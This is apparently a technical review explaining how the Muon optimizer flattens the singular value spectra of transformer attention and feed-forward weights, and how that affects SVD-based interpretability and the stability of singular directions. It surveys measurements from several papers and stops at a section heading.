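# Reading the top singular directions of transformers trained with Muon and other orthogonalizing optimizers

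## Attention circuits, singular values and the Muon update

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, stores what it has learned in large matrices of numbers called weights. To work out what a matrix does, interpretability researchers often use singular value decomposition (SVD) to split it into a ranked list of simple components, then interpret the strongest few. People who train models often estimate how many of these components a matrix really uses and track that number across checkpoints (saved copies of the weights).

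Both habits took shape when nearly everyone trained transformers with the optimizer Adam, a rule for turning each round of error signals into a change in the weights. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a different rule, which gives every component of a weight change about the same strength. Developers now use it to train several of the largest open models. If Muon also makes the components of the weights themselves more even in strength, the strongest few may account for much less of what a matrix does. Judging how far that would undermine the usual readings requires knowing which matrices researchers read, what an SVD gives them, and what Muon does at each step.

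### The matrices inside an attention head

A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector by multiplying it by a matrix, computes something, and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. Its width, d, is in the hundreds for small models and can reach tens of thousands for large ones. It has no preferred axes, since one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. A single coordinate of the residual stream therefore need not mean anything, so researchers look for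 meaningful directions instead.

The two main types of layer are feed-forward layers, which work on each position separately, and attention layers, which move information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, each with its own four matrices. The query, key and value matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V have shape d_h × d, where d_h is the head dimension, often 64 or 128. Each compresses a residual vector from d dimensions to d_h. The output matrix W_O has shape d × d_h and expands a vector from d_h dimensions back to d.

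An attention head computes a query W_Q x from a destination token's residual vector x and a key W_K y from an earlier source token's residual vector y. Their dot product is the attention score. A softmax then turns the scores for all source tokens into fractions that sum to one. The head averages the value vectors W_V y using those fractions as weights, multiplies the average by W_O, and adds the result to the destination's residual stream.

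Written out, the score is xᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)y, and each source token contributes (W_O W_V)y times its attention fraction. The four matrices therefore affect the model only through two products:

- the QK circuit, W_QᵀW_K, which determines where the head attends;
- the OV circuit, W_O W_V, which determines what the head writes once it attends somewhere.

(Elhage and colleagues use "circuit" for a longer product that also multiplies in the model's embedding matrices, so that it runs from tokens to tokens. For an SVD of a head's weights the inner product is the relevant object, and the shorter usage is common.)

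Both products are d × d matrices, but their rank is at most d_h because their factors share an inner dimension of d_h. In a model with d = 4,096 and d_h = 128, the OV circuit has almost 17 million entries and at most 128 nonzero singular values. The forward pass never forms the full matrix, since multiplying by the two thin factors takes far less computation. Researchers form it because the factors aren't unique. If we multiply W_V on the left by any invertible d_h × d_h matrix and W_O on the right by its inverse, the head computes the same function. The SVD of W_V alone partly reflects this arbitrary choice, but the SVD of the product doesn't depend on it.

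### Singular value decomposition

The SVD writes a matrix W as a sum of terms:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors v₁, v₂, … have length one and are perpendicular to each other, as are u₁, u₂, …. The numbers σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the singular values, and the whole list is the spectrum. Multiplying W by an input x gives the sum of σᵢ(vᵢ·x)uᵢ. Each term takes the component of x along vᵢ, scales it by σᵢ, and outputs the result along uᵢ. A pair (uᵢ, vᵢ) is a singular direction of the matrix, and the top singular directions are those with the largest σᵢ.

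In an OV circuit, the head reads along vᵢ at the source token and writes along uᵢ at the destination. A QK circuit computes attention scores and writes nothing to the residual stream. Its SVD splits each score into a sum of terms σᵢ(uᵢ·x)(vᵢ·y), where x is the vector at the destination token and y is the vector at the source. A term raises the score when uᵢ·x and vᵢ·y have the same sign, and lowers it when their signs differ.

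The case for starting at the top rests on a standard theorem of Eckart and Young. Among all matrices of rank k, the closest to W in total squared error is the sum of its first k terms, and the squared error left over is the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values. With a steep spectrum, one whose values fall fast, five or ten terms may reproduce nearly the whole matrix. With a flat spectrum the theorem still holds, but it offers little comfort: the best ten terms out of 128 may capture barely more than any other ten would. (Near-ties between singular values also make the individual directions poorly determined, which is a separate difficulty.)

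### Measuring how a matrix spreads its energy

Researchers use a handful of summary numbers for steepness. The energy of a singular direction is its squared singular value, and its energy share is that energy divided by the total:

qᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

The stable rank is the total energy divided by the largest energy, or the reciprocal of the top direction's energy share. It depends heavily on σ₁. If σ₁ doubles and the other singular values stay the same, the stable rank can fall to nearly a quarter of its old value.

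Effective rank uses the whole spectrum. One first normalizes the spectrum so that it sums to one, like a probability distribution, then takes the entropy of that distribution, then exponentiates. A matrix with k equal nonzero singular values has effective rank exactly k, so one can read the result as a count of directions in use. The trouble is that authors normalize different things. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, use the energies:

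effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ)

Other papers put the singular values themselves into the same formula, with pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) in place of qᵢ. The difference is not small. Consider a matrix with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1, next to a matrix with a hundred equal singular values:

| Measure | One value of 10, ninety-nine of 1 | A hundred equal values |
|---|---|---|
| Energy share of the top direction | 50% | 1% |
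| Stable rank | 2.0 | 100 |
| Effective rank, from energies | 19.7 | 100 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 88.2 | 100 |

The first matrix uses 2, 20 or 88 directions, depending on the measure of rank. Effective rank can be computed from the singular values or from their squares, the energies. Squaring exaggerates the large values, so the energy version is always lower unless the spectrum is flat. Two papers that report effective ranks of 60 and 90 may therefore be describing identical matrices. For QK and OV circuits, none of these ranks can exceed the head dimension, however wide the residual stream is.

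### One step of Muon

An optimizer starts from the gradient G, which measures how a slight change in each weight would affect the model's error. Muon then does the following for each weight matrix.

1. It adds G to a decaying running total of past gradients, the momentum matrix: M ← μM + G. In PyTorch's *Muon*, the version in the widely used PyTorch software library, μ is 0.95 by default.
2. It replaces M = USVᵀ by O = UVᵀ. Here U and V hold the singular directions of M, and S holds its singular values. The directions stay and every nonzero singular value becomes one. This is orthogonalization.
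3. It shrinks the weights slightly (weight decay) and takes the step: W ← W − ηλW − ηcO, where η is the learning rate, λ the decay strength, and c a factor that depends on the matrix's shape.

The factor c compensates for O having smaller entries when the matrix is larger. An orthogonalized A × B matrix of full rank has entries with a root mean square of 1/√max(A, B). One of PyTorch's three options, which comes from Moonshot AI, sets c = 0.2·√max(A, B). This raises the root mean square to 0.2, close to that of an update from AdamW (Adam with weight decay). Under all three options, c is a single number for the whole matrix, so it scales all of the update's singular values equally.

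Computing an SVD at every step would take too much compute, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with the Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. It first divides M by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, so that all singular values lie between 0 and 1. Starting with the result as X, it then repeatedly applies the odd polynomial aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, where a, b and c are scalar coefficients. Each application leaves the singular directions unchanged and maps each singular value σ to aσ + bσ³ + cσ⁵. The coefficients are chosen so that repeating this map pushes all values between 0 and 1 towards 1.

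An odd polynomial maps zero to zero, so a few iterations can't raise very small singular values to 1. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar, 2026) calculates the effect of five iterations with the coefficients 2, −1.5 and 0.5. Normalized singular values above about 0.05 end up close to 1, while those below about 0.003 end up at 0.1 or less and contribute almost nothing to the step. PyTorch's default coefficients (3.4445, −4.775 and 2.0315) raise small values faster, but they map 1 to about 0.70, so the large values scatter around 1 without converging. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) uses both sets, with eight iterations of the faster coefficients followed by two of the slower ones to bring the values to 1.

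How much Muon flattens the spectrum depends on how uneven the momentum's singular values are, and Magakyan and colleagues found them very uneven. They tracked the momentum matrices of GPT-2-style models with 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters during training. In the largest model, each tracked matrix had one outlying singular value, often ten or more times larger than the rest, and many values near zero. Muon lifts many of those small values to the level of the outlier. This lifting matters for training. When the researchers kept only the top half of the directions in each update, the models learned almost as well as with full Muon, but with only the top tenth, they used training text around 50% less efficiently. In some late layers, the typical normalized singular value also shrinks quickly as models grow. If those trends continue, five rounds of the iteration will fail to bring many singular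 values close to one in the largest models, so "every singular value becomes one" is an idealization that holds better for some layers than for others.

### A two-by-two example, and the contrast with Adam

Suppose the momentum matrix is

M = [5.5 4.5; 4.5 5.5],

with the semicolon separating the rows. It has two singular directions. One lies along (1, 1), with strength 10, and the other along (1, −1), with strength 1. Plain gradient descent with momentum would move the weights ten times as far along the first as along the second, and 99% of the update's energy would go into the first.

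Muon keeps both directions and sets both strengths to 1, which here gives the identity matrix, [1 0; 0 1]. Dividing the matrix by its Frobenius norm (about 10.05) reduces the weak direction's strength to 0.10. Five rounds of Newton–Schulz with the coefficients 2, −1.5 and 0.5 then raise it to 0.20, 0.38, 0.69, 0.96 and 1.00. The strong direction starts at 0.995 after the division and stays near 1.

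Adam scales each entry of the update separately. It keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so that weights with large and small gradients move by similar amounts. *Delving into Muon and Beyond* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with Muon's scaling along singular directions. Without the averaging, a simplification that Wang and colleagues use in their theory, Adam reduces to taking the sign of each entry. All four entries of M are positive, so the update is [1 1; 1 1], which has singular values 2 and 0. Adam therefore removes the weak direction, which Muon raised to full strength.

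That example is unfavorable to Adam. If M had been [10 0; 0 1], with the same two strengths along the coordinate axes, taking signs would have given the identity matrix, as Muon does. Adam's effect on the singular values depends on how the singular directions align with the coordinate axes, while Muon's doesn't. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for a one-layer model that stores facts. Muon learns rare and frequent facts about equally well however the model represents them. Adam does so for some representations, but for others the smallest singular value of its first update is at most a quarter of the largest.

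The weights themselves need not have a flat spectrum, because they are the sum of many updates whose directions change over training, plus the random starting values and the effect of weight decay. In attention, researchers read the product of W_O and W_V, but Muon orthogonalizes the changes to each matrix separately. If the two matrices change by ΔO and ΔV, the OV circuit changes by W_O ΔV + ΔO W_V + ΔO ΔV. The first two terms depend on the existing spectra of W_O and W_V, which may be steep. The same applies to the QK circuit.

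### Which parameters Muon updates, and in which models

Muon is for the matrices in a network's hidden layers, which in a transformer means the attention and feed-forward weights. AdamW usually trains everything else: the embedding matrix that turns tokens into vectors, the unembedding (or output head) that turns the final vector into predictions, and scalars and vectors such as biases and normalization gains. *MuonIO* (2026) uses this split as its baseline and then tests a replacement for AdamW on the embedding and output head. Because of this split, when interpretability researchers translate an attention head's output into words by multiplying it by the unembedding, they normally combine a Muon-trained matrix with an AdamW-trained one.

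A model's training code may not follow this split, so it is worth checking. The PyTorch documentation recommends AdamW for embeddings, but its sample code assigns every two-dimensional parameter to Muon, including embedding tables.

Muon doesn't improve training equally for all hidden matrices. Wang and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model with different mixtures of Adam and Muon and compared the loss on held-out text after 10,000 steps, where lower is better. Using Adam throughout gave 3.92, and using Muon on all attention and feed-forward matrices gave 3.57. Muon on only the query and key (QK) matrices barely helped, at 3.89, while Muon on only the value and output (OV) matrices gave 3.76. Using Muon on the feed-forward matrices as well as the OV matrices recovered nearly the full gain, at 3.59. The OV matrices therefore account for much more of Muon's advantage than the QK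 matrices, at least at this size. Qi and colleagues, however, found that Muon did not consistently beat Adam in runs with no weight decay and with separately set learning rates for matrices and vectors.

Large laboratories have nevertheless adopted Muon. DeepSeek-AI used it for most modules of both DeepSeek-V4 models, which have 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters, and for the 552-billion-parameter backbone of their successor, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Magakyan and colleagues list Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 and the Chinese model GLM-5 as trained with Muon.

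The two DeepSeek models differ in ways that matter for reading their weights. *DeepSeek-V4* follows the usual split, with AdamW on the embedding, the prediction head and the normalization weights. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the embedding and prediction head instead get a momentum update that evens out the sizes of its rows and columns, which is not the same as evening out its singular values. The newer model also uses head-wise Muon for queries and keys. Standard Muon stacks the query matrices of all heads in a layer and orthogonalizes the stack as one matrix, whereas head-wise Muon orthogonalizes each head's matrix separately. DeepSeek-AI found that the head-wise version worked better and cites GLM-5 and Kimi-K3 as further evidence.

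For a single head, how the updates from standard and head-wise Muon differ depends on the stack's shape. If the heads' combined width is at most d, exact orthogonalization makes the rows of the stack orthonormal. Each head's slice then also has equal singular values, so splitting the stack before orthogonalizing changes only which directions the head's update contains. If the combined width exceeds d, the rows can't all be perpendicular, and standard Muon can give a head an update with unequal singular values. Head-wise Muon still makes them equal, provided the head's momentum has full rank.

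## How evenly Muon-trained weights spread their energy

Several groups have compared the singular value spectra of Muon-trained and Adam-trained weights, and found Muon's flatter in nearly all their measurements. It is less clear how flat Muon's spectra are in absolute terms. Some researchers describe energy spread over many directions, while others call Muon-trained weights "strongly low-rank", meaning that a few directions dominate. For anyone planning to interpret the top ten directions of a matrix, absolute flatness matters more than the comparison with Adam.

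### Entropy and effective rank

The most detailed measurements come from Wang and colleagues, who trained their 160-million-parameter model on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, with ten random seeds. They summarized each spectrum with four numbers, all based on energies:

- normalized entropy, which is the entropy of the energy shares divided by ln n, its largest possible value for n nonzero singular values;
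- effective rank;
- the energy share of the top ten directions;
- the quartile ratio, which is the 75th percentile of the energies divided by the 25th.

A flat spectrum has high entropy and effective rank, a low top-ten share, and a quartile ratio near one. The quartile ratio is insensitive to outliers because it compares two points well inside the spectrum. Effective rank is n, the number of singular values, raised to the power of the normalized entropy. The two measures therefore carry the same information, but a small difference in entropy can mean a large difference in effective rank. With 2,048 singular values, entropies of 0.90 and 0.95 correspond to effective ranks of about 955 and 1,399.

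Wang and colleagues found that Muon gave much flatter spectra than Adam from the start of training in the attention value and output matrices and the feed-forward output matrix. Muon's results barely changed between seeds, while Adam's varied widely and also fluctuated during training. The other feed-forward matrices showed the same pattern, and a 0.7-billion-parameter model again had higher entropy and effective rank under Muon. They plot these results as curves, so the direction of the difference is easier to cite than its size. They mention the query and key matrices in only one sentence, which reports that Muon flattened those spectra too.

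In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in a much larger model. Their model, Moonlight, has about 16 billion parameters and uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which a small router matrix sends each token to a few of many feed-forward "experts". They trained Moonlight with Muon and a second model, Moonlight-A, with AdamW and otherwise identical settings. Over the first 1.2 trillion tokens of training, they computed the normalized entropy of the energies for six groups of matrices. Average entropy was higher with Muon in every group at every checkpoint, and the gap was widest in the routers. At the 1.2-trillion-token checkpoint, entropy was higher with Muon for over 90% of individual matrices.

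Liu and colleagues averaged query matrices together with output matrices, and key matrices together with value matrices. Each average therefore mixes half of the QK circuit with half of the OV circuit, and Wang and colleagues criticize the analysis for pooling matrices that serve different functions. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) measures the query, key and value matrices separately and finds higher entropy and higher stable rank under Muon in all three. The effect also appears outside language models. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) finds that in networks that classify three-dimensional shapes, both stable rank and effective rank are higher with Muon in most layers.

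These measurements are of individual matrices such as W_V and W_O, whereas interpretability researchers decompose products of them, such as the OV circuit. A product's spectrum also depends on how its factors align. If W_V's strongest output direction matches W_O's strongest input direction, their top singular values multiply, and the OV circuit's spectrum can be steeper than that of either matrix. It can be flatter if the strong directions of one matrix align with the weak directions of the other.

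### Stable rank

Many methods for compressing a model replace each weight matrix with a low-rank approximation. In *NuMuon*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether Muon's full-rank updates would make these methods work less well. They trained a 28-layer model with the Qwen3-0.6B architecture on 16.8 billion tokens and tracked each weight matrix's stable rank, divided by the largest rank the matrix could have. A perfectly flat spectrum would score 1.

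The weights' stable rank stayed far below the maximum throughout training under both optimizers. With AdamW, it dropped sharply at the start and then levelled off. With Muon, it stayed high for the first few hundred of the 8,000 steps, then gradually settled, and in the feed-forward matrices it tended to end up somewhat above AdamW's level. The attention matrices behaved similarly. Dolatabadi and colleagues then checked Moonlight and Kimi K2, two large models that Moonshot AI had trained with Muon, and again found stable ranks that were a small fraction of the maximum, though they had no AdamW-trained version of either model for comparison.

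Moonlight appears in both sets of results, with higher entropy than its AdamW counterpart but a low stable rank. Both sets agree that Muon gives flatter weights, since Dolatabadi and colleagues also find that its stable rank is higher. The remaining question is how the same weights can look spread out when measured by entropy but concentrated when measured by stable rank.

Part of the answer is that even untrained weights don't score 1. Most weight matrices start as random numbers, and a random matrix doesn't have a flat spectrum. For a large square matrix of independent random entries, standard results put the stable rank at 25% of the maximum and the effective rank (from energies) at about 61%. For a random matrix three times as long as it is wide, the stable rank is about 40% of the maximum. A trained square matrix at 10% has therefore lost about 60% of its starting stable rank, not 90%.

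### One large singular value among many equal ones

The rest of the answer lies in how strongly stable rank reacts to the largest singular value. Take a matrix with 2,048 singular values, of which one equals 10 and the rest equal 1. The total energy is 100 + 2,047 = 2,147, so the stable rank is 2,147/100, or about 21. That is 1% of the maximum. Now compare it with a matrix that really does use only 21 directions:

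| Measure | One value of 10, 2,047 of 1 | 21 equal values, 2,027 zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 21.5 | 21 |
| Effective rank, from energies | 1,732 | 21 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 2,034 | 21 |
| Energy share of the top 64 directions | 7.6% | 100% |

Stable rank barely distinguishes the two matrices, although the first has an almost flat spectrum. Its normalized entropy is 0.98 and its quartile ratio is exactly 1, so it would count as very evenly spread by the measures that Wang et al. and Liu et al. used. It would also count as strongly low-rank by stable rank, and both descriptions are accurate.

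Dolatabadi and colleagues infer from low stable rank that the weights should have accurate low-rank approximations. This is right for the second matrix, but the best 64-term approximation of the first would miss 92% of the energy. Stable rank alone can't justify the inference, and their compression experiments are a better test of it. Low stable rank could similarly mislead an interpretability researcher studying the first matrix. Its top direction is worth examining because its singular value is much larger than the rest, but there is no particular reason to examine the second through sixty-fourth.

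The example shows that the two findings are compatible, but Muon-trained matrices may not have this shape. A real spectrum could instead have several dozen large values followed by a long, gently sloping tail, which could also combine a low stable rank with a fairly high effective rank. Determining the shape for a given matrix requires the full list of its singular values, which takes little compute to get for one matrix.

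In *Muown*, Lion, Hübler and colleagues (2026) studied why the largest singular value keeps growing during Muon training without weight decay. In a 500-million-parameter model, it moved in step with the length of the matrix's longest row (the row whose weights have the largest sum of squares). Alignment between rows mattered much less, and the measure of alignment they used rose briefly early in training and then stayed bounded. When they fixed every row's length at its initial value, the singular value's steady growth disappeared. So a matrix's top singular value can grow because some of its rows grow long. But they tracked its size rather than its share of the energy, and stable rank wouldn't fall if the other singular values grew in proportion.

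### Why flat updates can leave uneven weights

Muon's updates spread their energy almost evenly across singular directions. *Musec* (2026) tracks them while a medium-sized NanoGPT model trains, and reports near-full effective rank in attention and feed-forward matrices. But the weights are a sum of thousands of updates. 10,000 equal steps along one direction add up to a length of 10,000 steps if they all have the same sign, but typically only about 100 if their signs are random. Weight decay shrinks every singular value by the same percentage, so it doesn't directly change their shares of the energy. It does make old updates fade, so the weights come to reflect whatever recent updates have kept reinforcing.

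In *Spectrally Targeted Muon*, Goyal and Ramkumar (2026) tested which part of an update makes the weights uneven by orthogonalizing only part of each update. They trained a 12-layer transformer on 800 million tokens of FineWeb and set a threshold on the momentum's singular values. In one set of runs, they changed the singular values above the threshold to one and left the rest alone, and in another they changed only those below it. The original singular values in this model were all far below one, so any direction left alone contributed almost nothing to the update.

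The weights kept an effective rank similar to ordinary Muon's when the strongest directions of the momentum were left alone. (Goyal and Ramkumar compute effective rank from singular values, not energies.) When only the strongest directions got full strength, the effective rank fell further than it did with AdamW. The weights' spectrum therefore stays flat as long as the few strongest directions of the momentum don't dominate the update.

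Goyal and Ramkumar also looked at why. To first order, an update ΔW changes the i-th singular value of a weight matrix by

uᵢᵀ ΔW vᵢ,

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the matrix's own singular directions. The rest of the update rotates those directions and leaves the singular values alone. For a random update to a 768 × 768 matrix, about 1/768 of the energy would go into changing singular values. Every optimizer they tested put in more than a random update would, though still only a small fraction. The optimizers differed in where it went. AdamW concentrated it on the leading directions, which reinforces whatever is already strong. Muon spread it almost evenly across the spectrum.

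An experiment on a small image classifier gave the opposite of the language-model result, with well-spread weights in the runs that orthogonalized the top directions. The important singular values of the classifier's momentum were mostly above one, so setting the top ones to one shrank them instead of boosting them. In both models, shrinking the momentum's strongest directions relative to the others kept the weights even.

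A flat weight spectrum did not by itself make the language model better. Ordinary Muon reached a final loss of 3.28, and a variant that left only the few strongest directions of each momentum matrix unchanged reached 3.31. Lower thresholds left many more directions unchanged, and the loss rose as high as 3.77 even though the weights kept their rank. The feed-forward output matrices barely trained at these thresholds, so their rank isn't informative. AdamW with a gradual learning-rate warmup reached 3.40 with much less evenly spread weights. Goyal and Ramkumar conclude that keeping the spectrum flat is easy and isn't what lowers the loss. This seems at odds with Wang and colleagues, who credit Muon's flatter spectra with its better learning of rare facts. Both could still be right, because average loss on web text may depend very little on rare facts.

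Dolatabadi and colleagues found a similar effect using stable rank. Their optimizer, NuMuon, keeps only the top k directions of each update, all at equal strength. The smaller they made k, the lower the stable rank of the final weights.

They also propose an explanation, which is less convincing. They measured the angles between the space spanned by the top 64 output-side singular directions of the weights and the corresponding space for the updates. Under Muon the spaces stayed far apart throughout training, which they read as a sign that Muon ignores the structure of the weights. But a Muon update has nearly equal singular values, so its top 64 directions are close to arbitrary. The spaces could look far apart even if the update also pushed along the leading directions of the weights. Goyal and Ramkumar's test doesn't have this problem, because it relies only on the singular directions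 of the weights.

### What else differed between the runs

Comparing two optimizers fairly is difficult, since each works best with its own settings. The main comparisons handled this in different ways:

| Comparison | Learning rate | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 160 million parameters | Chosen by grid search | None for either optimizer |
| Liu and colleagues, 16 billion parameters | Same rate and schedule for both | 0.1 for both |
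| Dolatabadi and colleagues, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.01 for Muon, held steady and then lowered; 0.0003 for AdamW, lowered along a cosine curve | 0.1 for Muon, none listed for AdamW |

Liu and colleagues ran the cleanest of the three comparisons. Their scaling factor matches the size of Muon's updates to AdamW's, so both models could use the same learning rate. The difference in entropy therefore can't come from one optimizer taking much bigger steps. The comparison's main weakness is that it includes only one pair of models, whereas Wang and colleagues had ten seeds. The 90% figure also comes from a checkpoint saved before the final lowering of the learning rate, so it may not hold for the finished Moonlight model.

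In their comparison, Dolatabadi and colleagues changed the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and apparently the weight decay together, so it is hard to say how much of the gap in stable rank comes from Muon itself. Goyal and Ramkumar found that AdamW ended with a higher effective rank when they warmed up the learning rate, so the schedule alone can matter. Weight decay matters too. Without it, the final weights still contain the full random starting matrix, and the largest singular value tends to drift upward under Muon.

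Another difficulty is that Muon usually learns faster. After the same number of tokens, the Qwen3-0.6B model had a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) of 19.2 on a standard text with Muon and 25.4 with AdamW. These comparisons match models by training length, so the models usually differ in quality as well as in optimizer. Matching them by loss would help to separate the two effects.

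None of this seems likely to reverse the basic result. Muon's weights came out flatter with and without weight decay, in dense models and in a mixture of experts, and by both entropy and stable rank. The size of the difference is much less certain, especially for the largest models. Moonlight, at 16 billion parameters, is the largest of these models to have a matching model trained with AdamW. Liu and colleagues summarize that comparison by entropy, though they also plot the singular values of each matrix. Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, has a stable-rank measurement but no AdamW version to compare it with.

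## When a singular direction is well defined

Interpreting a singular direction only makes sense if the direction is well defined, which it is when its singular value is well separated from the others. When several singular values are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can replace their directions with quite different ones. A flatter spectrum fits the same number of singular values into a narrower range, so Muon may make the top directions less reproducible, as well as giving them a smaller share of the energy.

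### Equal singular values

Suppose two singular directions of an OV circuit have the same singular value σ, so that the SVD contains σ(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ). Rotate the output directions by any angle φ:

u₁′ = cos φ u₁ + sin φ u₂

u₂′ = −sin φ u₁ + cos φ u₂

We then rotate v₁ and v₂ by the same angle. If we multiply out u₁′v₁′ᵀ + u₂′v₂′ᵀ, the mixed terms cancel and leave u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ. The matrix hasn't changed, so the new vectors give an equally valid SVD. The two rotations have to match, since rotating only the inputs or only the outputs would change the matrix.

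For example, suppose a head writes "animal" when it reads "cat" and "city" when it reads "Paris", equally strongly and along perpendicular directions. An SVD might return those two pairs, but it could just as well return "cat plus Paris" with "animal plus city", and "cat minus Paris" with "animal minus city". Anyone interpreting the second version would conclude that the head mixes animals with cities, although it still writes "animal" when it reads "cat" alone.

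The matrix determines the plane of inputs, the plane of outputs, and which output each input produces, but it doesn't determine a particular set of axes within the planes. With k equal singular values, the planes become k-dimensional spaces, and the choice of axes has k(k − 1)/2 free angles, or 45 when k = 10.

### How far a small change turns a direction

Exact ties are rare in trained weights, so near-ties matter more in practice. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, restate a limit that Davis and Kahan proved for symmetric matrices in 1970 and Wedin extended to singular vectors in 1972. The sine of the angle by which a direction turns is at most the size of the disturbance divided by the gap:

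sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / δ

E is the change to the matrix, and ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of E. The gap δ is the distance between the direction's singular value in one matrix and the nearest of the other singular values in the other matrix, so computing it requires both spectra. Yu and colleagues prove a variant that requires only the original spectrum, but for symmetric matrices it doubles the bound to 2‖E‖ / gap.

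A small matrix shows how much the gap matters:

[1+e 0.05; 0.05 1]

Without the two entries of 0.05, the matrix has the coordinate axes as its singular directions and 1 + e and 1 as its singular values, so the gap is e. The 0.05 entries form a perturbation E with ‖E‖ = 0.05, which rotates the top direction by an angle θ, where tan 2θ = 0.1/e.

| | e = 1 | e = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values before the disturbance | 2 and 1 | 1.02 and 1 |
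| Singular values after it | 2.002 and 0.998 | 1.061 and 0.959 |
| Turn of the top direction | 2.9° | 39.3° |
| Davis–Kahan limit | 2.9° | 55° |
| Limit from the original gap alone | 5.7° | none |

The same disturbance turns the top direction by about 3 degrees in one case and 39 in the other. After the larger turn, the new top direction is about (0.77, 0.63), with 60% of its squared length along the old first direction and 40% along the old second. A list of related words made from it would mix the lists for those two old directions.

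The singular values moved by only 0.04. No singular value can move by more than ‖E‖, however small the gaps, so a spectrum plot or an effective rank can be reproducible even when the singular directions are not.

The theorem gives a ceiling, and the actual turn depends on the kind of disturbance. For two close singular values σᵢ and σⱼ, a small disturbance turns their directions into each other by roughly

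(uᵢᵀEvⱼ + uⱼᵀEvᵢ) / 2(σᵢ − σⱼ).

Terms of the form uᵢᵀEvᵢ, which Goyal and Ramkumar measured, change the singular values instead, but they can still reorder the directions. For example, subtracting 0.05 from the first entry of [1.02 0; 0 1] leaves both directions on the axes but moves the second ahead of the first. Comparing only the top directions before and after would suggest a 90-degree rotation.

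Random noise usually rotates singular directions less than the worst-case bound allows, because it spreads over many pairs of directions. *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) gives sharper bounds, in which the term that depends on the gap grows with the matrix's rank but only logarithmically with its dimensions. These bounds should therefore be more useful for attention circuits, whose rank is at most the head dimension. Training updates aren't random noise, though, so the bounds may not hold for the next checkpoint.

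### Same file, same directions

A head whose 128 singular values fall evenly from 2 to 1 has a flat spectrum, with an effective rank (computed from energies) of about 119, but no two of the values are equal. Neighbouring values differ by 0.008, or 0.4% of the largest.

Rounding errors in computing an SVD act like a small disturbance. According to Netlib's *Further Details*, part of the guide to the LAPACK linear algebra library, they change a direction's angle by around the machine precision times the largest singular value, divided by the gap. In 32-bit arithmetic that is about 0.002 degrees for this head, so running the SVD twice on one file gives essentially the same directions. The signs may differ, because flipping uᵢ and vᵢ together leaves the matrix unchanged. The documentation for PyTorch's *torch.linalg.svd* warns that different hardware and software may return different vectors.

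Training changes the head's circuit between checkpoints by far more than rounding error does, so a gap tens of thousands of times larger than the rounding error can still be too small. If the change is a matrix with a largest singular value of 0.02, just 1% of the circuit's own, it is 2.5 times the gap, and the theorem allows the directions to rotate by any angle. Getting the same directions twice from the same file shows that the software works, but not that the next checkpoint will have them too.

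An, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training*, apply Wedin's theorem to single training steps. Their optimizer, MACRO, orthogonalizes its updates as Muon does but also holds each matrix's largest singular value at a fixed R. With learning rate η and second singular value σ₂, the top direction turns in one step by at most about

η × R / (R − σ₂).

At a learning rate of 0.01, the one-step limit is about 6 degrees if σ₂ is 10% below R, but there is no limit if σ₂ is 1% below R. In a 330-million-parameter model trained at this rate, the measured angles fluctuated from step to step but stayed stable overall, and the input and output directions followed similar paths. Checkpoints are usually hundreds or thousands of steps apart, too far for the one-step limit to be much use.

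Muon tends to shrink the gaps between singular values, but it also spreads the disturbance across many directions, so its singular directions don't necessarily turn faster than Adam's. In a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, an update with equal singular values has a ‖E‖ only 1/32 as large as an update that puts the same total energy into one direction. Finding out which effect is larger over thousands of steps would take matched Adam and Muon runs with checkpoints saved at the same steps.

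### The gaps in GPT-2's heads

In 2022, two interpretability researchers posted translations of GPT-2 medium's singular directions into words online. A commenter pointed out that directions with nearly equal singular values would be mixed together. In the plotted spectrum of one OV circuit, nearly all the values seemed to be about 10 or about 0. If so, only the space spanned by each group of directions would be meaningful.

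The researchers agreed with the principle but replied that their plot was misleading. The circuit's rank is only 64, so its singular values drop to zero after the 64th, and on a logarithmic scale that drop made the first 64 look flat. When the researchers replotted only those 64, the values fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and none was very close to its neighbours. Spectra in other heads looked similar.

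This answer is reasonable for the strongest directions. If the values start near 10, as the commenter read them, each is about 4% smaller than the one before. The gap at the top is about 0.44, so a disturbance of size 0.1 could turn the top direction by at most about 17 degrees. The gap at the bottom is about 0.03, so the same disturbance could turn a direction completely. The exchange also concerned a model that predates Muon. If a head's 64 values instead fell evenly from 10 to 5, every gap would be about 0.08, and a disturbance of 0.1 could turn even the top direction completely.

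### Stable, meaningful and important directions

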